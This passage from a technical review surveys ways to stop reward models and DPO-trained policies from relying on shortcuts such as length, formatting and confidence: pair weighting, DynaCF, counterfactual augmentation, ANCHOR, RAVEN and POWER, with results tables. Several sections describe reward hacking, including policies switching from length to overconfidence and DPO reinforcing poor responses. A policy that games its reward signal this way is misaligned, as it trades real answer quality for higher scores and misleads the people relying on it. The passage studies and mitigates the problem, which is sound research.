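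Weights designed for noisy labels could strengthen a shortcut, because they reduce the influence of pairs that contradict it, whether or not those pairs are mislabelled.

### How weights can make length uninformative

Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of responses, one response is longer than the other, and one is confident while the other is hedged. The longer response wins in 700 pairs. To balance length, a developer gives each of those pairs a weight of 500/700, or 0.71, and each of the other 300 a weight of 500/300, or 1.67, so that both groups have a total weight of 500.

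| Winning response | Pairs | Weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer and confident | 500 | 0.71 | 357 |
| Longer and hedged | 200 | 0.71 | 143 |
| Shorter and confident | 200 | 1.67 | 333 |
| Shorter and hedged | 100 | 1.67 | 167 |

The pairs in which the longer response wins and those in which the shorter one wins now have a total weight of 500 each, so length alone no longer predicts the label. The effective sample size is 840. Dropping 400 of the pairs in which the longer response wins would achieve the same balance but leave only 600 pairs.

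Confident responses win 70% of the time before weighting and 69% after it. In a Bradley–Terry model with one coefficient per feature, weighting reduces the reward for being longer from 0.80 points to −0.04, but the reward for being confident stays at 0.80. A developer who had measured only length would see a balanced dataset, but the reward model would still favour confidence.

Weights also fail if the shortcut has no counterexamples. If the longer response won in all 1,000 pairs, there would be no exception to give extra weight to. If it won in 999, the one exception would need a weight of 500, and the effective sample size would be about 4.

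Balancing can also overcorrect when the feature is correlated with quality. Suppose judges ignore length and pick the more accurate answer 80% of the time, and the more accurate answer is the longer one in 700 of 1,000 pairs. The longer answer then wins 620 times. If the developer weights the pairs so that longer and shorter answers win equally often, the model learns a bias against length that the judges don't have. It predicts that the more accurate answer wins 71% of the time when it is longer and 87% when it is shorter.

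### Length balancing

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested the all-or-nothing version on reward models built from Llama-7B. They grouped pairs by the difference in length between the preferred and rejected responses, in steps of ten tokens. They then balanced opposite groups. For example, if the preferred response was longer by 20 tokens in more pairs than it was shorter by 20, they randomly dropped pairs from the larger group until the two were the same size. This gives the dropped pairs a weight of zero and leaves the loss and the remaining pairs unchanged.

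They used three datasets: WebGPT (questions answered from web sources, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with upvotes as labels) and RLCD (dialogues with synthetic labels). Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy on test pairs, then the correlation between length and reward among eight responses to the same prompt.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
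| Length-balanced | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| About half the pairs, low-confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| All pairs plus random pairings | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation with length on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed it on RLCD. It also lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points. If the test pairs still favoured longer responses, some of that loss is expected when a model stops relying on length, because always picking the longer response is right for 56% to 63% of the pairs in these datasets. But the balanced WebGPT model was hardly better than guessing, so it had learned little else that predicts preferences.

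The policies gave mixed results too. On Stack, the policy trained against the balanced reward model wrote responses averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy, and won 57% of comparisons with it. On RLCD, it averaged 82 tokens compared with 94 and won only 44%. Simulated judges, which may favour longer responses, decided these comparisons. When Singhal and colleagues rewarded policies only for length, those policies beat the starting model about as often as policies trained against ordinary reward models did. The Stack result is therefore more convincing, since the policy won despite writing much shorter responses.

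Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward gaps during training. Most gaps stayed near zero, and the model's confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. They suspected that a small set of easy, length-biased pairs dominates training. Training only on pairs the model was less sure of, shown in the third row, lowered the correlation somewhat but reduced accuracy on all three datasets.

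### A length weight for DPO

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MWPO*, used a graded weight instead of dropping pairs. They multiply each pair's DPO loss by

σ(λ · (length of rejected response − length of preferred response))

With λ = 0.01, a pair gets weight 0.27 if its preferred response is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. An exponent on the weight weakens the effect.

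Under this formula, if a response is d tokens longer than its rival, the weights on votes for and against it have the ratio e^(−λd). In a model that fits average preferences and doesn't memorise single votes, this lowers the fitted reward gap by exactly λd. The weighting therefore has the same target as a fixed penalty of λ per token, whether or not the data contain a length bias of that size. If λ is too small, some of the bias remains, and if it is too large, the model learns to prefer answers that are too short.

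The experiments fit this reading. With Mistral-7B and the length weight alone, responses were more than 20% shorter than DPO's at every strength tested. Moderate strengths also raised the length-controlled win rate above DPO's, but at high strengths the responses became so short that they could leave out key information.

The full method combines this weight with a second one, σ(g), which favours pairs that the policy already orders correctly with a large gap. Used alone, σ(g) also raised win rates, but it made responses longer than DPO's, and they grew longer still as Xu and colleagues increased its strength. Pairs with a large gap tended to have longer preferred responses, so favouring these pairs also favoured length. This is direct evidence that a weight based on preference strength can amplify a shortcut. The result may not apply to preference strength rated by people, because DPO sums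 its reward over tokens and so tends to give longer responses larger rewards.

With both weights, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.8%, compared with 15.1% for DPO, and the average length was 1,557 tokens instead of 1,719. Accuracy on the mathematics set GSM8K fell from 33.1% to 30.0%.

### DynaCF: weights from edited responses

Length is easy to count, but a model may also rely on formatting, tone or stock phrases. DynaCF, which Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) introduced in June 2026, estimates this reliance by editing responses and watching how the scores change. It works in four steps:

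1. Before training, fixed rules produce edited versions of each preferred response, for example by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or making the tone more neutral.
2. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the edited versions against the same rejected response.
3. The sensitivity s is the average absolute change in the reward gap, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the order of the two responses.
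4. The pair's loss gets the weight max(0.1, 1 − s).

If the gap is 1.5 and falls to 1.1 without the bullet points, the weight is 0.6. If it falls to 0.3, the weight is the minimum of 0.1. The method changes only the pair weights and never trains on the edited responses.

The rules edit only preferred responses, so when the winner is short and plain there is little to edit, and the pair should usually keep most of its weight. Pairs that go against the shortcut therefore gain relative influence, as in the length example, without anyone counting wins. But the method needs an editing rule for each kind of surface feature, so it can't detect a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

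Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models for one pass on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences. They tested them on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs have surface features that point towards the worse response. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the results depended heavily on when the weights were set:

| Timing of the weights | RM-Bench, hard pairs | RM-Bench, overall |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 41.3% | 69.0% |
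| Once, before training | 38.5% | 66.4% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 40.2% | 67.7% |
| Repeatedly throughout training | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Fixed weights did worse than no weights. Liu and colleagues explain that an untrained reward model has not yet formed the preferences the edits are meant to test, so weights computed early suppress useful pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less from the full method than the smaller model did, rising from 49.8% to 54.4% on hard pairs and from 72.2% to 74.2% overall. On RewardBench 2, the smaller model improved by 2.6 points and the larger one by 0.1. Scoring the edited responses added about 12% more computation to training.

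DynaCF is the best evidence so far that pair weights can reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once, but Liu and colleagues don't report the spread across repeated runs and did not train a policy against the reward models. For ordinary chat, an edited response needs to share only 55% of its tokens with the original, so some edits may remove substance as well as style. DynaCF's sensitivity measure also grows when the model widens all of its score gaps, even if its relative reliance on style stays the same.

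### Adding pairs that break the shortcut

Where counterexamples are rare or missing, developers can write new ones. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set, responses with a list beat responses without one 65.5% of the time. Reward models trained on that set disagreed with the majority of human judges on about 40% of test pairs whose responses differed mainly in one of the five features.

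To correct a reward model's reliance on a feature, the researchers took pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. They then created a new training pair with the original preferred response labelled as better than the altered one. This technique, counterfactual data augmentation, changes the data but not the loss. Unlike reweighting, it can add counterexamples that the dataset lacks.

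Fine-tuning on the new pairs reduced average disagreement with human judges from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these increases to overcorrection, since the original models favoured lists about as much as people did and favoured flattery less. Like balancing, the method can make a model penalise something that people reasonably prefer. Crome, described in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), instead uses edited responses to train models to distinguish real improvements from changes of style.

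The random pairings that Singhal and colleagues tested also add data. In each new pair, a rejected response to one prompt is labelled better than a response to a different prompt. These pairs don't target length, but they reduced its correlation with reward on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. Length balancing reduced the correlation further on two datasets but lowered accuracy on all three.

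Only Liu and colleagues compared reweighting with adding pairs within one method. When they also trained DynaCF on its edited responses, pairing each as a winner with the same rejected response, the average score over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on how much the new pairs counted. Both variants still beat ordinary training, which scored 71.9%. But these edits remove a feature from the winner, while Bharadwaj and colleagues add one to the loser, so the comparison doesn't establish whether reweighting or adding pairs is better in general.

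### When one shortcut replaces another

In the counts example, balancing length did not change the preference for confidence. A policy trained against that reward model can't raise its score by writing more, so it may learn to sound more confident instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed this with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning and subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting.

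| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and flattery did not change significantly. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from length to confidence. The penalty may also have raised confidence more directly, since dropping hedges makes a response shorter.

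This was a penalty on the policy's reward, and nobody has run the same test with pair weights. The result is still relevant to Xu and colleagues' length weight, which has the same target as a per-token penalty. DynaCF covers more features, but its editing rules leave some out.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can always show whether a correction removed a shortcut or replaced it with another, even if the true quality of every response is known. In their proof, the reward model and test set stay the same, and the correction succeeds or does harm depending only on the policy's starting point. They recommend training policies from at least two different starting models and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the policies' responses. They surveyed 30 published methods for correcting reward biases and found that none was reported with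 enough information to rule out that it had replaced one shortcut with another.

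## Tests on data unlike the training set

If longer responses tend to win in both the training and held-out pairs, a reward model that favours length scores well on both. Testing reveals a shortcut like this only if the prompts, responses or judges differ from those in training.

### How far a test departs from training

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) separates two of these changes by using test pairs with new prompts, responses from new language models, or both. A gold reward model labels all the pairs, so the judge stays the same. Other tests go further and change the judges or the whole dataset. The table is ordered from the mildest change to the most severe.

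| What is new in the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the pairs | New responses from the same models to the training prompts |
| Prompts or response models | Training prompts answered by a model released later |
| Prompts and response models | New questions answered by new models |
| Judges | A group of labellers left out of training |
| The whole dataset | Training on one helpfulness dataset and testing on another |
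| What the judges value | Training on helpfulness and testing on harmlessness |

The order is only rough. Judges who follow the same instructions may differ little, and InstructGPT's reward models were only about three percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferences of labellers they had not trained on.

RewardBench 2 tests reward models mostly on newly collected human prompts. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the first RewardBench. This drop overstates the effect of the new prompts because the format also became harder. On most items, the model must pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent.

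Pair weights have helped on new datasets, though not consistently. DynaCF's weights clearly improved accuracy on RM-Bench, but on the more general RewardBench 2 they helped the smaller model a little and the larger one hardly at all. TPO's test data was closer to its training data, since the tests mostly reused the training clusters.

### Gains that did and did not transfer

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether reward models trained this way work on other datasets. They used three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. For each dataset, a small teacher learned from the original labels on half of the training pairs, then labelled the other half for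 a student with 8 billion parameters. They tested the student on held-out pairs from that dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category.

The paper emphasises gains that failed to transfer. For example, a Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on another dataset, RAIL. The full results are more encouraging. Ordinary students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests on other datasets. The average gain on those datasets was 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 on the source datasets.

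But a student can beat its teacher and still be inaccurate. The table shows Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, except in the last row.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 63.9% | 53.0% |
| Ordinary student | 75.7% | 68.7% | 54.4% |
| Student with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 71.8% | 61.2% |
| Large model, original HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 73.5% | 61.0% |
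| Large model, the test dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 77.3% | 72.6% |

Even with the original labels, accuracy falls from 79.3% on HelpSteer3 to 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, a drop of 18.3 points. About 6.7 of those points reflect a harder dataset, since a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6%. The other 11.6 come from training on HelpSteer3 instead. The two datasets differ in many ways, including the average length of the preferred response (389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful), the sources of the responses and the labelling rules.

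Le and colleagues also separated the effect of poor labels from that of a new dataset. Across the tests on other datasets, the ordinary student was 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on the test dataset's own labels. When the large model learned from the source dataset's original labels instead, 5.2 points of that gap remained, so the teacher's mistakes accounted for only about 1.2. A weighting scheme that only corrected for bad labels could therefore have closed less than a fifth of the gap.

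### ANCHOR and simpler restraints

ANCHOR, the remedy that Le and colleagues propose, limits how far training moves the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score. The loss for each pair is

preference loss + λ · (average squared distance from the original model's hidden states)

The distance is measured in the last layer, over only the tokens of the two responses. The idea is that the original model already has features useful for judging many kinds of text, and that training on one dataset can overwrite them.

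ANCHOR raised the students' average gain over their teachers by about one point, both on the source datasets and on the others. It added about 14% to training time. In a further test on UltraFeedback prompts, it made the reward models 2.2 points better at picking the best of four responses. The weakest penalty tested, λ = 0.0001, did best, so an even weaker one might do better.

ANCHOR did not help in every case. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 2.6 points below its small teacher on Anthropic Helpful. A large Qwen model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels also scored below that teacher, so more accurate labels would probably not have solved the problem.

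For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, the researchers compared ANCHOR with simpler ways to restrain training. The table gives each student's gain over its teacher, in points.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restraint | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Low-rank training with half the rank | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Penalty on distance from the original parameters | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
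| ANCHOR | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

The comparison includes no pair weights, and early stopping alone added 2.3 points on Anthropic Helpful. Developers have reason to combine weights with early stopping and penalties on the parameters, each of which helps weights keep their effect. A study that introduces weights and early stopping together therefore needs an unweighted run with the same stopping rule. Without one, researchers may credit the weights with the benefit of early stopping.

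### Weighting the supervisors instead of the pairs

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied a different shift, in which weak supervisors label data unlike the data they trained on, as a radiologist might when reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. The strong model learns from these unreliable labels and is then tested on the same kind of data it learned from, so the experiments provide little evidence about how it would handle a further change of data.

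With image classifiers, the shift often made weak supervision useless. On 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image, the strong model ended up less accurate than its supervisor. Their method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns a weight for each:

1. The strong model first trains only on examples where all the supervisors agree, with equal weights.
2. It then trains on all the examples, using the weighted average of the supervisors' labels.
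3. After each batch, the weights shift towards supervisors whose labels agree with the strong model's predictions. They always sum to 1.

For preference learning, Jeon and colleagues trained three small reward models on one kind of pair and had them label another kind. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on those labels with a modified form of DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the policy's responses after this training to its responses before.

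| Source of the labels | Helpfulness to harmlessness | Summaries to human-like chat | Harmlessness throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 61.4% | 67.9% | 61.5% |
| Three supervisors, equal weights | 62.7% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| Three supervisors, learned weights | 64.0% | 70.4% | 63.6% |
| Original labels | 67.0% | 83.0% | 67.0% |

The learned weights beat equal weights by 1.3 and 2.3 points when the data shifted and by 2.2 points when it did not, so they did not help more under a shift. With 1,000 harmlessness prompts, each win rate in those tests has a margin of error of about three points. The modified loss may also explain part of the lead.

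Sentiment classification of Amazon reviews provides stronger evidence. When the reviews came from unfamiliar reviewers, learned weights raised accuracy from 68.5% to 71.1% for a Llama model and from 67.6% to 70.2% for a Qwen model of similar size. Without this change in reviewers, the gains were only 0.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

One weight per supervisor worked better than a separate weight for every combination of supervisor and example. This suggests that pair weighting may also work poorly, because a developer can estimate three weights from thousands of examples but has very little evidence for each of thousands of weights. DORM's experiments also used few weights, one for each dataset.

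RAVEN can't detect a mistake that most of its supervisors share, because the strong model begins by learning from their consensus. A bias towards longer responses could cause such a mistake. Le and colleagues report that the preferred response is the longer one in 59% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 43% of its harmlessness pairs. If all but one of the supervisors had learned to favour length from the helpfulness pairs, they would make the same mistakes on the harmlessness pairs, and RAVEN would reduce the weight of the one without that bias.

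### Two-level training for unseen domains

Jia (2024), in *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning*, trained a reward model specifically to work in domains for which it had no preference pairs. The method does need ordinary text from the new domain, such as questions with answers. It weights each text by

e^(r/β)

where r is the reward model's score for the text. With β = 2, a text that scores 2 points higher than another gets about 2.7 times its weight.

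Training has two levels. At the inner level, a policy learns to imitate text from one domain, weighted by the reward model. At the outer level, the reward model is updated so that the resulting policy gives higher probabilities to preferred responses in that domain. Jia repeats this across many training domains so that one reward model learns to give useful weights in all of them. For a new domain, the reward model stays fixed and weights that domain's text for a new policy.

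Jia tested the method with Flan-T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model, on two tasks. In the first, the policy continued Amazon reviews in a positive tone. Jia used three product categories for training and a fourth for testing. In the second, the policy answered questions from 18 Reddit communities. Jia split the communities into six groups of three and tested on each group after training on the other five. GPT-4 compared the policy's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset, and the win rates are averages over the six groups.

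| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on text from all domains | 55% |
| DPO on the training domains' pairs | 57% |
| PPO with text from the training domains | 57% |
| PPO with text from the test domain | 60% |
| Two-level training | 67% |

Two-level training had the highest win rate in all 18 communities. On the review task, it also had the highest median reward in all four categories.

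The test domains differ from the training set more in topic than in who judged, since Reddit users supplied the preferences in every community. Jia also chose the final reward model by its accuracy on "evaluation sets", a term that elsewhere in the paper refers to pairs from the test domains. If it means the same there, Jia used some preference labels from domains that were supposed to be unseen. A further run with equal weights on the new domain's text, for the same number of steps, would show how much of the 12-point gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from the weights.

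### What a weight cannot add

All of these methods depend on the training data containing something relevant to the new responses. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) describe two types of reward hacking that occur when the data contain very few comparisons of a response. In Type I, a poor response wins its few comparisons by chance, so training makes the policy write it more often. In Type II, a good response loses its few comparisons by chance, so training makes the policy avoid something it already did well.

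They prove that DPO and several of its variants can suffer from both. Their examples have three possible responses, with rewards between 0 and 1. With a probability of at least 10%, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of the best achievable by more than 0.15 in the Type I example and more than 0.1 in the Type II example. This holds however strongly DPO keeps the policy close to the starting policy, and however many comparisons the dataset contains in total. In the Type II example, the starting policy was already the best possible, so the shortfall came entirely from training.

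Extra weight on a rare pair cannot prevent this. Suppose response C is truly 1 point better than A, so a judge prefers it 73% of the time. The table compares one vote for C, the same vote with a weight of 50, and 50 separate votes. The fitted probability comes from minimising the weighted loss plus g²/2, a mild penalty that keeps the score gap g finite.

| Data | Chance that most votes favour the worse response | Effective sample size | Fitted probability that C is preferred |
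|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, weight 1 | 27% | 1 | 60% |
| One vote, weight 50 | 27% | 1 | 94% |
| 50 votes, split 37 to 13 | under 0.1% | 50 | 72% |

The weight of 50 makes the model far more confident but adds no evidence about which response is better. In the 27% of cases where the single vote goes to A, the model becomes 94% sure of the wrong order. Fifty separate votes bring the model close to the true 73% and would almost certainly show which response is better.

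The policy-ratio weights used to follow a changing policy carry the same risk, because they are largest for responses that the old policy rarely produced. Giving rare pairs less weight and stopping early is safer, since it mostly preserves the starting policy's preferences, but the model then learns least about rare responses.

Rashidinejad and Tian use a separate remedy for each error. Their method POWER addresses Type I by adding a term that makes the preferred responses in the dataset more likely, which favours responses with plenty of support. They prove that the resulting policy competes with the best policy that the data cover well. POWER does not solve Type II, and in their example it still falls more than 0.2 short of the best policy.

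To counter Type II, they let the labels change during training. Each label starts as recorded and moves towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the model. If a pair is rarely compared, its label reaches that value before the model has changed much, so the model keeps the starting policy's preference. If it is compared often, the model fits the recorded votes before the label gets there. The setting γ controls how fast the labels move, and so how many comparisons a pair needs before the model follows the data instead of the starting policy.

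### Regularisation, new comparisons and weights on the same data

Rashidinejad and Tian made one of the few direct comparisons between a weighting method and an alternative by running ROPO and POWER on the same data. ROPO is the weighting method, and it gives less weight to pairs that look mislabelled. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B. The columns marked "outside" use existing responses from other models, and those marked "own" use responses that the starting policy wrote.

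| Method | HelpSteer2, outside | HelpSteer2, own | UltraFeedback, outside | UltraFeedback, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| ROPO | 21.2% | 41.0% | 22.9% | 45.6% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER with changing labels | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

The full method beat ROPO by 3 to 10 points, with larger leads on outside responses, where the shift is greater. Some of that lead comes from POWER's adjustment for length rather than better handling of rare responses. SimPO also adjusts for length, and it beat ROPO in three of the four settings. The changing labels alone added 2 to 4 points to POWER. The results for outside and own responses come from different starting policies, so comparing them doesn't show the value of fresh responses.

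Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tested an earlier relative of ANCHOR. Their reward model keeps the original model's ability to generate text. While one output learns to score responses, a second continues to predict the text of the preferred ones, and both depend on the same hidden states. The total loss is

(1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

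Gemma-2B was trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested on held-out pairs and two datasets unlike the training data. Each table cell gives the accuracy with 40,000 training pairs, followed by the accuracy with 400,000.

| Method | Held-out pairs | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.8%, 72.1% | 70.3%, 73.4% | 69.1%, 71.2% |
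| Margin in the loss | 69.6%, 72.0% | 69.8%, 75.0% | 71.0%, 72.6% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5%, 71.5% | 68.8%, 72.1% | 71.9%, 71.2% |
| Three reward models combined | 69.9%, 72.8% | 72.2%, 76.8% | 71.1%, 73.7% |
| Text-generation loss | 71.5%, 73.2% | 78.7%, 79.8% | 73.0%, 73.4% |

A reward model trained with the text-generation loss on 40,000 pairs was more accurate on both unfamiliar sets than an ordinary reward model trained on ten times as much data. HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, so its scores have a margin of error of about six points, but the result was similar on RewardBench. There, the text-generation loss raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 40,000 pairs from 68.2% to 78.3%.

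The method also remained effective when Yang and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs. As they optimised policies against the reward models, the gold score stayed high with the text-generation loss, while most of the other methods showed clear over-optimisation. None of these comparisons includes pair weights. The most similar method tested was the margin, which gave inconsistent results.

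Hong and colleagues constrain the rewards directly, with a penalty that pushes their sum in each batch towards zero. They found that ordinary training makes the sizes of the hidden states vary too widely, which produces extreme rewards. The penalty improved on the plain Bradley–Terry loss in all four of their test types, including pairs with both new prompts and new response models. On RM-Bench, it added more than 5 points. A policy trained against one of these reward models wrote responses 40% shorter and gained 7% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2. DynaCF's weights helped most on RM-Bench, but the two studies used different models and training data, so their gains don't show which approach works better.

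Fresh comparisons address the lack of coverage directly, because judges vote on the current policy's responses. This method requires new labels in every round. Wolf and Kirk studied such rounds but did not compare them with reweighting the old pairs.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests of WPO, weighting the outside responses raised DPO's win rates by 4 to 6 points. Replacing those responses with a mixture that included the policy's own raised the win rates by 16 to 17 points. The comparison is rough because the new responses also came with new labels, which may explain part of the difference. Weighting also helped on the mixed data, so developers who can afford new comparisons may still benefit from it.
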